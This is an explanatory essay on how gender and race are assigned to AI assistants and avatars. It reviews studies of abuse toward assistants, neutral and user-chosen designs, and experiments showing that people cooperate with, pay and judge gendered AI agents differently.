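Neither study gives a rate for Alexa or ChatGPT. Lima and Morisseau (2025) point out in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* that outsiders cannot measure one because the companies do not release their customers' conversations.

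### How assistants answer abuse

Critics hold companies responsible for how their assistants reply to abuse, because the companies decide those replies. In 2017, journalists tried insults and sexual requests on Alexa, Siri, Cortana and Google Assistant, and got coy or submissive answers. In *Let's Change the Subject*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) put sexual comments, insults and demands to four commercial assistants, four older rule-based chatbots and four systems that had learned from data. They repeated the prompts to see whether the systems became more defensive. The systems gave an average of only 1.3 different replies to each prompt, so a user who persisted usually got the same answer again.

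More than 150,000 people signed a 2018 petition for firmer replies from assistants, and companies rewrote their scripts. Unilever's Lux soap brand released an add-on in 2022 that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer insults with insults. Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one in 2024 that explained why a remark was sexist. Bradesco had already given BIA the line "These words cannot be used with me or anyone else".

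Bradesco's advertisement for the new replies had 168 million views and more than 44,000 dislikes on YouTube by June 2021. Beatrys and Peruzzo analysed its 500 most-liked comments. Many commenters mocked the replies as an overreaction, and one promised to close their account. Others accused the bank of using feminism to sell itself while its human staff were still being harassed. These comments show how viewers reacted to the campaign, but not whether the replies deterred anyone.

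Lima and Morisseau expect such scripts to backfire, because people who feel controlled may do more of what they are told not to do. They cite a study of 1,486 Chinese students, many of whom found overtly positive portrayals of gender patronising, but such portrayals are quite different from an assistant that objects to an insult. They also cite a 2021 study in which a robot's feminist behaviour made it more credible to girls and reduced gender bias among boys, so answering back may work with some audiences.

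Even a neutral refusal can provoke gendered abuse. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (2025) describes a robot with a female-sounding voice that answered visitors' questions in a cathedral. When it ended a conversation with a group that kept going off topic, one of them called it "a whore".

In an experiment by Chin, Molefi and Yi, participants felt less angry and more guilty when the assistant answered abuse with empathy than when it avoided the subject or retaliated. Lima and Morisseau prefer mild replies such as "This could be misinterpreted". The UNESCO critics of flirtatious assistants might still find such a reply too tolerant.

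### Companions made for flirting

Some companies now sell the compliance that UNESCO objected to. Ani, the Grok companion that launched in July 2025, is blonde and wears a short black dress. Users raise an affection score by chatting, and at higher levels the character can appear in lingerie. xAI soon added a male companion called Valentine, so men are not the only intended customers. The harassment figures are of little use in judging such a product, because it is meant for sexual talk. The objection must instead be that a character which is always available and never loses interest teaches users to expect the same of women.

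Monash Lens' *From deepfakes to chatbots* (2025) reports on research in which most participants were women and gender-diverse people. They described fear and frustration about sexual uses of AI, and some feared their partners would cheat on them with a chatbot. They saw the technology as an extension of existing abuse and objectification. Their accounts are good evidence of how such products affect people who may never use them, but weaker evidence of how they affect users.

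One counterargument is that abusing an assistant hurts nobody. When users in South Korea manipulated a chatbot called Luda into acting as an obedient "sex slave", some people online called it a "crime without a victim", according to Vijeyarasa. Lima and Morisseau add that insults to an assistant may be play or a way to let off steam. They cite a 2008 study in which De Angeli and Brahnam found that users' abuse of a chatbot was more frequent and more aggressive than abuse in conversations between people, but concluded that the users knew their words were harmless.

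One reply to the argument that sexualising a chatbot has no victim concerns consent. The Skeptic's *There are serious ethical implications to sexualising AI chatbots* suggests that if people took a chatbot's stated preferences as its own, tricking it into sexual talk would amount to harassment. This reply depends on chatbots having preferences, which most people who make the "no victim" argument would deny.

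The other answer concerns people who overhear the abuse. In the 2021 experiment *‘Alexa, I feel for you!’ Observers’ Empathetic Reactions towards a Conversational Agent*, 140 participants watched a video of a man talking to an Amazon Echo. They felt more empathy for the device when he was rude, whether he called it "Alexa" or "Computer". Lima and Morisseau, who are sceptical of most claims about harm, accept that a sexist remark to an assistant can become a remark about women when other people are listening. A woman who hears her colleagues call Alexa a bitch may reasonably take it personally, though whether they then treat her worse is a separate question.

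### Companies that borrow a racial identity

In 2023, Meta created AI characters with their own Instagram and Facebook profiles. The profile of one, Liv, described a proud Black queer mother of two. Users rediscovered the profiles around New Year 2025, and Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked Liv about the team that made it. The chatbot replied that the team had no Black members. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their own origins, so this may be false. Meta removed the profiles within days, saying that a bug had prevented users from blocking them.

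Meta gave Liv a biography implying that it had children and had experienced racism and homophobia. None of this was true, and the biography appeared on platforms that earn money from people's attention. This complaint doesn't depend on who was on the team. Several women made a similar objection to the breast-screening chatbot that claimed to have survived cancer.

Earlier cases occurred on Instagram. Lima and Morisseau describe a 2019 video in which Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, told of "her" experience of sexual harassment. In 2020, computer-generated influencers that looked Black commented on racism during the Black Lives Matter protests. People criticised both as exploiting real suffering. Critics also think that putting an invented experience on the same level as a real one does damage.

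Black designers and advisers could create such characters and share the income. That would answer the charge of exploitation, but it would not rule out caricature. A Black adviser chose the picture for "Ebony", and some of the women who saw it still found it stereotypical. The argument is strongest against invented life stories and exaggerated signs of race, and much weaker against an assistant that has a Black woman's face and an ordinary name but no invented life story.

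### What remains without them

If companies drop such characters, the assistants that remain may not be neutral. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal argue in their 2020 paper *The Whiteness of AI* that people usually picture intelligent machines as white, in films, stock images, humanoid robots and the voices of assistants. They suggest that this happens because white people in English-speaking countries tend to treat whiteness as the norm, because racist stereotypes link intelligence and professional skill with white people, and because white machines fit a fantasy in which people of colour are absent even from the servant roles to which white societies once confined them. On this view, a company that removes its one Black character and keeps its white ones makes the problem worse.

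Replacing a human avatar with an orb removes skin colour but leaves the voice's accent. Gender is just as hard to remove. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it*, note that people often assign a gender to ChatGPT, typically male, even though its design gives no explicit gender cue. But UKRI's *Designing conversational assistants to reduce gender bias* reports that most users see the commercial voice assistants as female, despite the companies' efforts. If a company removes a female label, users may therefore still see the assistant as female, or see it as male instead.

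This is a serious objection to removing every marked identity, which UNESCO did not ask for. According to the New Statesman (2021), UNESCO advised recruiting more diverse teams, no longer making assistants female by default and programming them to discourage gendered insults.

### Calls for regulation

Vijeyarasa thinks voluntary changes have failed and wants laws. She points out that the European Union's AI Act requires risk assessments only for "high-risk" uses, which leaves out most assistants. The Act's bans would cover a voice assistant that distorted people's behaviour and encouraged dangerous conduct, but not one that merely reinforced a stereotype or made harassment seem normal. Canada requires gender-based impact assessments for government systems but not for private companies, and Australia plans to rely on its existing laws.

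She proposes that legislators classify gendered harm as high-risk, require companies to assess it and show they have minimised it, and penalise those that fail to do so. But she does not regard every female assistant as harmful, and mentions sexual health chatbots in Kenya that improved young people's access to information.

A regulator would first need to know how much harm there is, and the published harassment figures are too weak to serve as a baseline. Lima and Morisseau want companies to work with researchers on real conversation data, which would help whether or not the two are right to doubt the scale of the problem. They also worry that focusing on an assistant's voice lets companies off lightly, since rewriting a script costs far less than changing how they treat their own staff. In a 2023 survey they cite, 72 per cent of women in technology jobs said they had experienced sexism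 at work.

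## The case for neutral or user-chosen avatars

Proponents of neutral or user-chosen avatars argue that a company should not choose one identity for all its users. They want designers to either remove the demographic cue or let each user pick one. Supporters and critics of human identities, by contrast, mostly argue about which identity the company should choose. UNESCO's advice to stop making assistants female by default is consistent with neutral or user-chosen avatars, but it does not specify what should replace the female default.

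### Four designs that people confuse

If the bank stopped using Emma for every customer, it could go back to the blue circle, which has no human figure. It could use a gender-ambiguous face or voice, which seems human but is hard to class as male or female. It could assign Emma or James at random, so that a customer might get Emma one day and James the next. Or it could let customers choose from a menu.

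Discussions of "neutral" assistants often treat a circle and an ambiguous face as the same kind of avatar. *The design of neutrality* (Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli, 2026) takes up Seaborn and Pennefather's distinction between gender neutrality, the absence of gender cues, and gender ambiguity, a blend of masculine and feminine cues. A circle is neutral in this sense, while an ambiguous face still has plenty of cues that users have to interpret. Designers can treat race in either way too, for example by offering silver or teal robots instead of human skin tones.

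With random assignment, each conversation is as gendered as before, but a male voice carries out the requests in half of them. The bank can also keep comparing Emma with James. With a menu, the bank gives up control over the overall split, and its service will be mostly female again if most customers pick Emma.

### An ambiguous face on a bank's chatbot

In *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?* (2024), Aumüller and colleagues had 1,064 people use a working prototype of a bank's customer-service chatbot online, with either a gender-ambiguous face or an abstract icon. Participants made simple requests, such as asking for the opening hours, then said which gender the chatbot seemed to have and how much they would like to use it. They also chose their ideal design from a range of abstract icons and male, female and gender-ambiguous figures.

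People's willingness to use the chatbot did not differ significantly between the face and the icon. If the two groups were about equal in size, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably small. Replacing an ambiguous face with a circle would therefore probably have little effect on customers' willingness to use a bank's chatbot. The experiment did not test a clearly female face, so it does not show what a bank would lose by replacing Emma.

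People who read the ambiguous face as female were more willing to use the chatbot. A female identity may attract customers, as supporters of such identities believe. But the researchers could not control how people read the face, and people who enjoyed the conversation may have been more likely to imagine a woman, since friendliness is part of the female stereotype.

When participants chose their own designs, men had a significantly stronger preference for a female-looking chatbot than women did, and women were more open to gender-ambiguous designs. Participants who thought the chatbot's gender matched their preference were also more willing to use it, which supports letting users choose. This evidence is weaker if participants chose their ideal design after using the chatbot, because those who liked it may simply have picked something similar.

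Researchers at the same university later analysed two studies of banking chatbots, with 1,931 participants in total, and concluded in *Chatbots in Banking* that neither gender nor ease of use adequately predicted whether people would use one. One of the two studies may be the experiment above, so this finding may not be independent support.

### Nine faces and three groups of users

Neutral designs are partly meant for people who are neither men nor women, but few experiments include enough such people to analyse. Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli recruited 120 men, 119 women and 120 non-binary people from the United States, Britain and Ireland. The researchers said they were developing a virtual assistant and wanted feedback on a prototype. Each participant rated three masculine, three feminine and three neutral computer-generated faces, which the researchers had tested in an earlier study.

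The avatar's gender had no significant effect on any rating. The researchers had expected participants to rate feminine faces lower than masculine ones in "agency" (the ability to lead and decide) and higher in "communion" (kindness and care), and they had expected neutral faces to avoid both stereotypes. Men and women did not favour faces of their own gender, and non-binary participants did not favour the neutral ones. The large differences were between groups of participants.

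| Average rating of all nine faces | Women | Men | Non-binary participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to interact (1 to 7) | 4.20 | 4.52 | 2.77 |
| Agency (1 to 7) | 4.41 | 4.52 | 3.26 |
| Communion (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 4.36 | 3.15 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.38 | 2.73 |
| Attractiveness (0 to 100) | 49.7 | 52.8 | 28.1 |

The absence of an avatar effect is weak evidence that faces don't trigger stereotypes. The researchers cropped the faces at the forehead and left out hair, make-up, clothes, voice and movement, so participants had far fewer cues than Emma's customers would. The experiment also used only three faces of each kind, and because individual faces differ in many ways besides gender, it could probably have detected only a large difference between the kinds.

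The low ratings from non-binary participants are harder to explain. These participants also scored much lower than the others on questionnaires about sexist attitudes towards women and men. When Reina and colleagues adjusted for those scores, the groups no longer differed significantly on agency, communion or likeability, although they still differed on willingness to interact and attractiveness. The researchers think many non-binary participants were rejecting gender stereotypes, and perhaps the whole idea of a line from masculine through neutral to feminine. They also say response habits may be part of the explanation, because some people give high answers to every question, which would raise both their sexism scores and their ratings of the faces.

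One paper concludes that gender neutrality may be "actually detrimental" and recommends avatars with a mixture of masculine and feminine features that users can adjust. The first conclusion goes too far, because non-binary participants rated the masculine and feminine faces about as low as the neutral ones. The recommendation is reasonable but untested, since nobody in the experiment adjusted a face or saw a plain icon.

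Research on voices gives some support to the case for neutral avatars. Reina and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Danielescu and colleagues designed a voice called Sam with help from non-binary and transgender people. Non-binary listeners were significantly more likely than others to prefer a non-binary voice, particularly one that balanced masculine and feminine features. Danielescu and colleagues warned that mainstream users may at first find such voices strange or unintelligent.

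### What people hear in an ambiguous voice

The main objection to neutral designs is that users will assign a gender anyway. Mooshammer and Etzrodt tested this with 343 German-speaking participants. They made male, female and ambiguous versions of one synthetic voice and named the assistant Kim, which can be a man's or a woman's name in German. Each participant heard one version state a fact about aeroplanes (chosen as a stereotypically male topic), love (stereotypically female) or penguins (neutral).

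On a scale from 1 (male) to 5 (female), listeners rated the ambiguous voice 2.82 on average, close to the midpoint. That average came mostly from disagreement, as just 20 per cent chose the midpoint, while 46 per cent leaned towards male and 34 per cent towards female. Still, only about a quarter called the voice definitely male or definitely female, compared with about 90 per cent for the clearly gendered versions.

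An earlier voice, Q, produced a similar split. Copenhagen Pride and several partners developed it as a genderless voice for assistants. According to two of its producers, half of about 4,500 listeners rated it as ambiguous, and the rest divided equally between male and female. Listeners can also disagree about race. Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite a study by Holliday in which almost equal shares of listeners heard two of Siri's newer voices as Black and as white.

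Context can affect which gender people hear in an ambiguous voice. In Mooshammer and Etzrodt's experiment, the topic made no significant difference by itself, but listeners who thought of the topic as feminine heard a more feminine voice, and younger listeners tended to hear a more male one. *New study! How visuals shape the way we perceive voice assistant gender* (2025) reports that listeners tended to hear Quinn, Apple's gender-neutral Siri voice, as more female, especially when the screen showed a portrait of a woman. A company that pairs an ambiguous voice with a woman's face will therefore make the voice seem less neutral.

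Gender-ambiguous voices also have drawbacks. Participants in *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) heard an ambiguous voice as more robotic than a masculine or feminine one, and the survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* mentions that some people find ungendered robotic voices eerie. This fits Mohsenin and Munz's finding that such voices lower people's opinion of a product. These reactions are a disadvantage for an assistant meant to be good company, but a hospital worried that patients will mistake its chatbot for a nurse might prefer a voice that sounds robotic.

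These results show that designers can't make everyone hear a voice the same way, but an ambiguous voice can still be useful. If the aim is to weaken the association between women and obedience, a voice that a third of listeners hear as female is better than one that nearly everyone hears as female.

### Gender in plain text

Users may assign a gender to an assistant even when it has no face or voice. Wong and Kim (2023), in *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female*, ran five studies of the text chatbot with 1,552 people. In the first, people watched a short clip of ChatGPT doing tasks such as summarising an article or helping with code. Of those who had to call it male or female, 75 per cent chose male. When a second study let people answer "neutral", 93 per cent did so, 7 per cent chose male and nobody chose female.

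Most people don't think of ChatGPT as a man, but they lean that way if they have to decide. Wong and Kim tested this less directly by asking 400 people what human first name they would give ChatGPT. Of the names participants considered male or female, 81 per cent were male. The most popular was Chad, perhaps because it sounds like "Chat", but male names still made up 78 per cent after the researchers removed every name that began with "Ch".

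The last study showed that whether people see an assistant as male or female depends partly on what it is doing. Half of the 300 participants watched ChatGPT summarise a text and saw it as slightly male. The other half watched it give emotional support and saw it as slightly female. Stereotypes of competent men and warm women would predict this result. It also means that a company cannot determine an assistant's perceived gender, or make it seem genderless, through design alone. A customer who asks the blue circle about mortgage rates and then about coping with debt after a divorce may picture a man the first time and a woman the second.

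Newer models show a similar tendency. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026) had 1,060 American adults hold short text chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, knowing they were talking to an AI. The models were instructed to come across as anything from "very masculine" to "very feminine". When the instruction was "neither masculine nor feminine", participants rated them 2.73 on average on a scale from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine), slightly on the masculine side of the midpoint. Even this result doesn't measure how the models sound when nobody mentions gender, because they were following an instruction about it.

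Participants judged the models' gender by style and subject. They noticed terms such as "sweetie" and "darling" in some chats and short, blunt replies in others. One person rated a model with "very feminine" instructions slightly masculine because its knowledge of mixed martial arts reminded them of a husband or brother. Some participants doubted their own reasoning. One woman had taken football as a masculine sign, then remembered that she had watched a match the day before.

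Designers can make wording more neutral, at least in some languages. Japanese has several words for "I", and some suggest the speaker's gender. In *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024), people saw ChatGPT as feminine when it called itself *atashi* and as masculine when it used *boku* or *ore*. When it used *watashi*, written with a Chinese character, they classed it as ambiguous or genderless significantly more often than as feminine.

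Explicit gender labels can also affect how people behave. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024) had 402 people play a game in which each player could cooperate or try to gain at the partner's expense. People cooperated 47.5 per cent of the time with AI partners labelled non-binary and 48.5 per cent with those labelled as having no gender. Both rates fell between those for partners labelled female (55 per cent) and male (40.3 per cent).

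Users do assign a gender to neutral avatars, but this objection is easy to overstate. Fadaei and colleagues found a masculine lean of about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, so a blue circle that customers imagine as slightly male is still far less gendered than an assistant named Emma.

### What choice solves and what it leaves

When users choose an avatar from a menu, it matters less that they assign it a gender, because they can pick one they are comfortable with. A menu also accommodates users with different preferences. No single avatar would have satisfied both the men and the women in Aumüller's experiment, and the older Black Americans whom Maxim and colleagues surveyed strongly supported an assistant that few companies would have made their default. The company also doesn't need to assign an avatar based on traits it has inferred about the user.

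Users can still choose a stereotype. If men tend to pick a female assistant, as the banking experiment suggests, many of them will go on giving orders to a woman's voice, and UNESCO's concern remains. Defenders of choice can fairly reply that a company does less wrong by offering a stereotype as one option among several than by imposing it on everybody. But if obedient female voices worsen how users see women, they presumably do so whether or not the listener chose them.

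User choice also doesn't help people who share a device but didn't choose its voice. A smart speaker in a kitchen may have one voice for a whole family and its guests, so the children hear one person's preference every day. The company still decides which options to offer, and Alexa+ has only feminine and masculine voices, which leaves out anyone who wants neither. A menu of racial identities would need the same care over names and pictures as the breast-screening chatbot did, because a caricature is just as insulting when it is one of several options.

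Letting users choose an avatar also makes its effects harder for researchers to measure. If customers who choose Emma trust the bank more than those who choose James, the bank cannot tell whether Emma inspires trust or trusting people prefer Emma. It could find out by assigning an avatar to a random share of customers before offering them the menu.

### Why the default matters

Offering a choice of avatars helps only the users who make a choice. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one in ten of a bank's customers ever changes its assistant. If the default is Emma, a human avatar, at least 90 per cent of customers will keep her. If the default is a plain circle, at most 10 per cent will have an assistant with a human identity. Whenever few people change their settings, the default affects which avatars people have far more than the range of options does.

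Indirect evidence suggests that options alone don't change how people think of an assistant. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (2021) studied how users write about their assistants and found that up to 76.5 per cent called Alexa "her", and more than 81 per cent did so for Siri. People tended to see the assistants as female whether or not a male-sounding voice was available. Pronouns are only a rough guide to settings, since someone could switch to a male voice and keep saying "her" out of habit, or could have chosen a female voice deliberately. But if having the option were enough to undo the female default, "her" should have been less common where a male voice was available.

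Companies can avoid the problem by requiring users to choose, as Apple did for Siri in American English and OpenAI does for ChatGPT's voices. The order of the list then becomes a weaker default, because someone in a hurry may take the first voice. The company should therefore shuffle the list for each new user.

Asking users to choose an avatar during set-up makes sense for a personal agent such as Muse, which someone may use every day for years, but it would annoy someone who only wants to know when the bank closes. For such brief exchanges, a circle with an optional menu of avatars is the better default. Aumüller's experiment suggests that customers would be about as willing to use a chatbot with a circle as one with an ambiguous face.

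## How an assistant's gender changes the way people treat it

Whether a bank should keep Emma, replace her with a circle or offer a menu depends partly on how customers would treat Emma and James if both gave the same service. The most useful experiments change only the assistant's gender and measure how people behave when real money is at stake.

### A game with labelled partners

The clearest evidence about behaviour comes from the cooperation game that Bazazi and colleagues ran with 402 people in Britain. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard economics game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Players earned 70 points each if both cooperated and 30 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 100 points and the other got nothing. Defecting earned a player 30 points more whatever the other did, but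 if both defected, each earned less than half of what they would have if both had cooperated. The researchers converted the points into a cash bonus, which averaged £3.91.

Each participant played ten rounds, each with a new partner. In the first two rounds, participants learned only whether the partner was a human or a bot. In the other eight, they also saw a gender label (male, female, non-binary or none), and each participant saw all eight combinations of partner type and label in random order. The label was an icon and a line of text, with no name, face or voice. The partners were fictional and a computer picked their moves at random, so differences in how people treated them could not come from how the partners played.

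In every round, participants also predicted their partner's move, which let the researchers separate two motives for defecting. Someone who defects while expecting the partner to cooperate is exploiting them, knowingly taking the 100 points at their expense. Someone who defects because they expect the partner to defect is acting out of distrust, to avoid ending up with nothing. The table combines human and AI partners, so each column covers 804 choices.

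| | Female-labelled partners | Male-labelled partners |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 471 (58.6%) | 319 (39.7%) |
| Defected to exploit | 162 (20.1%) | 89 (11.1%) |
| Defected out of distrust | 171 (21.3%) | 396 (49.3%) |

Bazazi and colleagues report exploitation as a share of defections, which is 48.6 per cent for female-labelled partners and 18.4 per cent for male-labelled ones. These shares exaggerate the contrast, because people defected much less often against female-labelled partners (41.4 per cent of choices) than against male-labelled ones (60.3 per cent). As a share of all choices, exploitation was 20 per cent for female-labelled partners and 11 per cent for male-labelled ones. Female-labelled partners therefore received more cooperation but also nearly twice as much exploitation, while male-labelled partners mostly met with distrust.

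Both results seem to come from participants' belief that female-labelled partners were more likely to cooperate. They expected female-labelled partners to cooperate 73 per cent of the time and male-labelled partners only 40 per cent of the time. When they expected cooperation, they exploited the partner in 28 per cent of cases, whichever label it had. On these figures, a female label made participants expect cooperation more often, but it did not make them more willing to exploit a partner they expected to cooperate.

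People bring the belief that women cooperate more than men from their dealings with humans. According to *Large losses from little lies*, a paper on players who misrepresent their gender, both men and women in earlier experiments expected women to cooperate substantially more in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The belief is mostly wrong. Bazazi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 272 studies that found no significant overall difference in cooperation between men and women, although women did cooperate more when men and women played each other.

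Participants' predictions of whether their partner would defect are the weakest part of the data. Someone who defected for the extra points may have said that the partner would have defected anyway, and that excuse is easier to believe about a man. Some of what looks like distrust of male-labelled partners may therefore have been exploitation.

Participants also encountered all the labels within a few minutes, so many probably guessed that the experiment was about gender. That could have exaggerated the differences if people felt they were supposed to react to the label, or reduced them if people tried to seem fair. A bank's customer would encounter only Emma and would have no reason to think about gender.

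The paper's strongest-looking significance tests compare the results with simulations in which the researchers shuffled people's predictions. These tests show that people's choices depended on what they expected, but not that gender labels mattered. However, the gap in cooperation is so large (19 percentage points) that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

### When the partner is a bot

People cooperated more with partners labelled female than with those labelled male, but the gap was smaller when the partner was an AI (55.0 against 40.3 per cent) than when it was human (62.2 against 39.1 per cent).

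Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* (2025), a press release about the study, emphasises that people exploited female-labelled AI more than female-labelled humans, in about 24 per cent of choices compared with 16 per cent. But they also exploited male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, in about 15 per cent of choices compared with 7 per cent. The exploitation rate was about eight points higher for AI than for humans with either gender label, and about nine points higher for female labels than for male labels, whether the partner was a bot or a human. Female-labelled bots were exploited most because both effects applied to them, and there is no sign that either effect increased the other.

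Across all ten rounds, people who expected their partner to cooperate exploited a bot in 33 per cent of cases and a human in 25 per cent. People therefore seem to have had fewer scruples about exploiting a bot, whereas the female label mainly changed how they expected their partner to behave.

The next table splits the choices about AI partners by the participant's gender. It covers 223 women and 179 men, and some rows add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

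| | Cooperated | Exploited | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a female-labelled AI | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Women with a male-labelled AI | 44% | 13% | 44% |
| Men with a female-labelled AI | 48% | 30% | 23% |
| Men with a male-labelled AI | 36% | 18% | 46% |

Men and women both cooperated more with female-labelled bots, and both also exploited them more. The preference for female labels was 17 points among women and 12 among men, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Men exploited bots more than women did, and they exploited female-labelled bots in 30 per cent of their choices, the highest rate for any pairing in the experiment.

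There is only thin evidence that men are especially ready to exploit female partners. When participants expected their partner to cooperate, men exploited 35 per cent of female-labelled partners and 30 per cent of male-labelled ones, with human and AI partners combined. Women exploited 22 and 25 per cent respectively. Both gaps could be due to chance. It is much clearer that men exploited partners more often than women did.

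Women also distinguished less between female and male labels when the partner was a bot. They cooperated with 69 per cent of female-labelled humans and 38 per cent of male-labelled ones, a gap of 31 points. With bots, the gap was 17 points. Among men, it was 14 points with humans and 12 with bots. Women may favour their own gender partly out of a sense of fellowship that a label on a bot does not fully evoke.

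Bazazi and colleagues conclude that giving an AI a gender can increase people's willingness to cooperate with it, mainly because people in their experiment cooperated with bots almost as much as with humans, whereas in earlier studies people cooperated significantly less with AI that had no gender. But this compares different experiments in different countries, and the gap between cooperation with AI and with humans can vary by country even without gender labels. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, which used no such labels, Americans cooperated with 36 per cent of AI partners and 49 per cent of humans, while the figures in Japan were 41 and 42 per cent.

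The experiment's totals imply that about 56 per cent of participants cooperated with the bot that had no gender label, as many as cooperated with the female-labelled bot and far more than cooperated with the male-labelled one. The comparison is imperfect because the round with the unlabelled bot always came near the start, when people may have been more generous. Still, it gives no support to the idea that adding a gender helps, and it suggests that a male label may reduce cooperation.

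These results may also not apply to Emma and James because of what the researchers told participants about the bots. They said the bots had learned the game by watching humans and playing one another, and had then had to choose a gender based on that experience. A participant who believed this could reasonably treat the gender as a clue to how the bot would play, whereas a bank's customers know, or can guess, that somebody in marketing picked the name.

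### Johan and Johanna

Researchers at the University of Limerick used much stronger cues and a more ordinary task. They had 189 people do office work in virtual reality with AI assistants that took one of three forms: a text chatbot, a desk robot with no face or movement, and a human-like avatar that sat beside them. The avatar was either a man called Johan or a woman called Johanna. All the assistants used the same language model. Loupia (2026) reports in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* that 93 people worked with Johan and 96 with Johanna, so no participant could compare the two directly.

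Participants divided 4 Swiss francs between themselves and an assistant. On average, they gave the assistant 42 centimes less when it was named Johanna than when it was named Johan. Both women and men gave Johanna less, according to *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (Tilo, 2026), an article about the published paper.

News stories have put the gap at 10.25 per cent, usually suggesting that this is a share of Johan's pay. That can't be right if each person divided a single pot of 4 francs, because 42 centimes is 10.25 per cent of about 4.10 francs, which is more than the whole pot. The published figure must be the gap as a share of the pot, give or take some rounding, since 42 centimes is 10.5 per cent of 4 francs.

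The gap in pay is therefore bigger than the headlines suggest. If Johan received 2 francs on average, Johanna's 1.58 francs would be 21 per cent less. Tilo compares the 10.25 per cent with the global gender pay gap of around 18 per cent, but the two are not comparable because the global figure is a share of men's pay.

Participants paid Johanna less than Johan, but not because they thought she had done less work. The researchers found no significant differences in how much participants trusted the two avatars or credited them for the work. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) reports that people also tended to trust male agents more, but this contradicts the paper's text, which Tilo quotes. With groups of 93 and 96, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it may have missed a small difference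 in trust. A company that asked its customers only about trust would have missed the difference in pay.

What participants said in interviews did not match how they treated the assistants. They said they had no preference for male or female attributes and wanted to be fair. Landymore (2026), in *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*, adds that many denied being influenced by human-likeness, although they had given the human-like assistants more trust, credit and money than the other kinds.

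Johanna may have earned less because people habitually undervalue women's work, but the quality of the avatar could also explain the difference. Participants saw Johanna as less human-like than Johan, and human-like assistants earned more in this experiment. If the designers happened to give Johan a more convincing face, voice or way of moving, he might have earned more for that reason alone. Earlier research makes this a real possibility. A 2021 study that Bazazi and colleagues cite found the reverse of this result, with people seeing female bots as more human-like than male ones.

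Both explanations could be true. People may judge the same animation less human when it has a woman's body and therefore pay it less, which would still be a gender bias. With only one avatar of each gender, the study can't separate the effect of gender from the effects of each avatar's other features. The researchers could test this by building several versions of Johan and Johanna and checking whether the pay gap persists among pairs that look equally lifelike.

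The payment is also an odd measure, because software has no use for money and a purely selfish participant would keep all 4 francs. The money participants gave was more like a gesture of appreciation. The management researcher van Zelderen had run earlier experiments with the same two characters at the University of Zurich. The university said he found that people show more appreciation to AI colleagues with human traits than to a robot or a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and value their contributions more. The gap in appreciation does not show that anyone would pay a real woman less, but it still matters if customers are less patient with Emma or leave her lower ratings.

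### Managers who give or withhold an award

Emma and Johanna both serve their users. Social role theory predicts that people will react differently to a female-looking AI that has power over them, since many associate leadership with men. Psychologists call the resulting prejudice against women in charge a problem of "role congruity", because the stereotype of a warm, accommodating woman clashes with what people expect of a boss.

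In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) tested whether a manager's gender affects how people see it, using 556 American adults. Participants first had two minutes to pick out a robber from five cartoon suspects. Then they did the puzzle again in teams of three, chatting by text. The researchers told each team that a manager would choose its best player, who would win an extra 50 pence. They described the manager as a human or an AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender, but actually picked the winner at random. The puzzle had no obviously correct answer, so the players had little basis for disputing the choice.

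Participants showed no strong preference between managers beforehand. Afterwards, those who had won rated their manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair than those who had lost did, and were more eager to work with a similar one. Winners responded more favourably to male managers, whether human or AI, while losers were more critical of female managers, especially the female AI.

The details of this pattern rest on small groups. The 556 participants were split among six kinds of manager, with about 93 participants each, of whom about 31 won the award. The researchers also analysed men and women separately, leaving around 15 winners of each sex per manager. With four ratings for each, there were many chances for a striking result to occur by luck. The finding that winners like their manager better is solid, but the differences between male and female managers needed a larger test.

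In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), from the same laboratory, used the same game and random award in two experiments with 2,505 people in total, this time with only AI managers. They published their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out only the interesting results. They also wanted to know whether evidence of ability would protect female managers from harsher judgement.

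In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager that used "she", "he" or neither. Half the descriptions portrayed a strong problem-solver who takes the initiative, and the other half portrayed a manager who sometimes struggles with complex problems and prefers guidance. Gender made no significant difference to any of six ratings, alone or in combination with ability or the award. The experiment was large enough to detect an effect just above the conventional threshold for a small one, so it probably did not miss anything important.

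The award had the largest effect, explaining 5 to 7.5 per cent of the variation in each rating. The description of the manager's ability mattered much less, and mainly to losers, who judged a capable manager more favourably on all six ratings. A company that has to refuse a customer something may therefore gain more by showing that its assistant is competent than by changing the assistant's gender.

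The second experiment replaced the descriptions with computer-generated faces, which the researchers made by reverse correlation. In this technique, people repeatedly choose which of several randomly altered versions of a face best fits a description. Averaging their choices produces a picture of the face they have in mind. This time gender made a difference, but in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. Participants rated feminine-looking managers as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, particularly when the manager had given them the award.

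| Experiment | Gender cue | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Yasseri | Label and a representative image | Preferred male managers | Harsher on female managers, especially AI |
| Han and colleagues, descriptions | Pronoun in a text | No significant difference | No significant difference |
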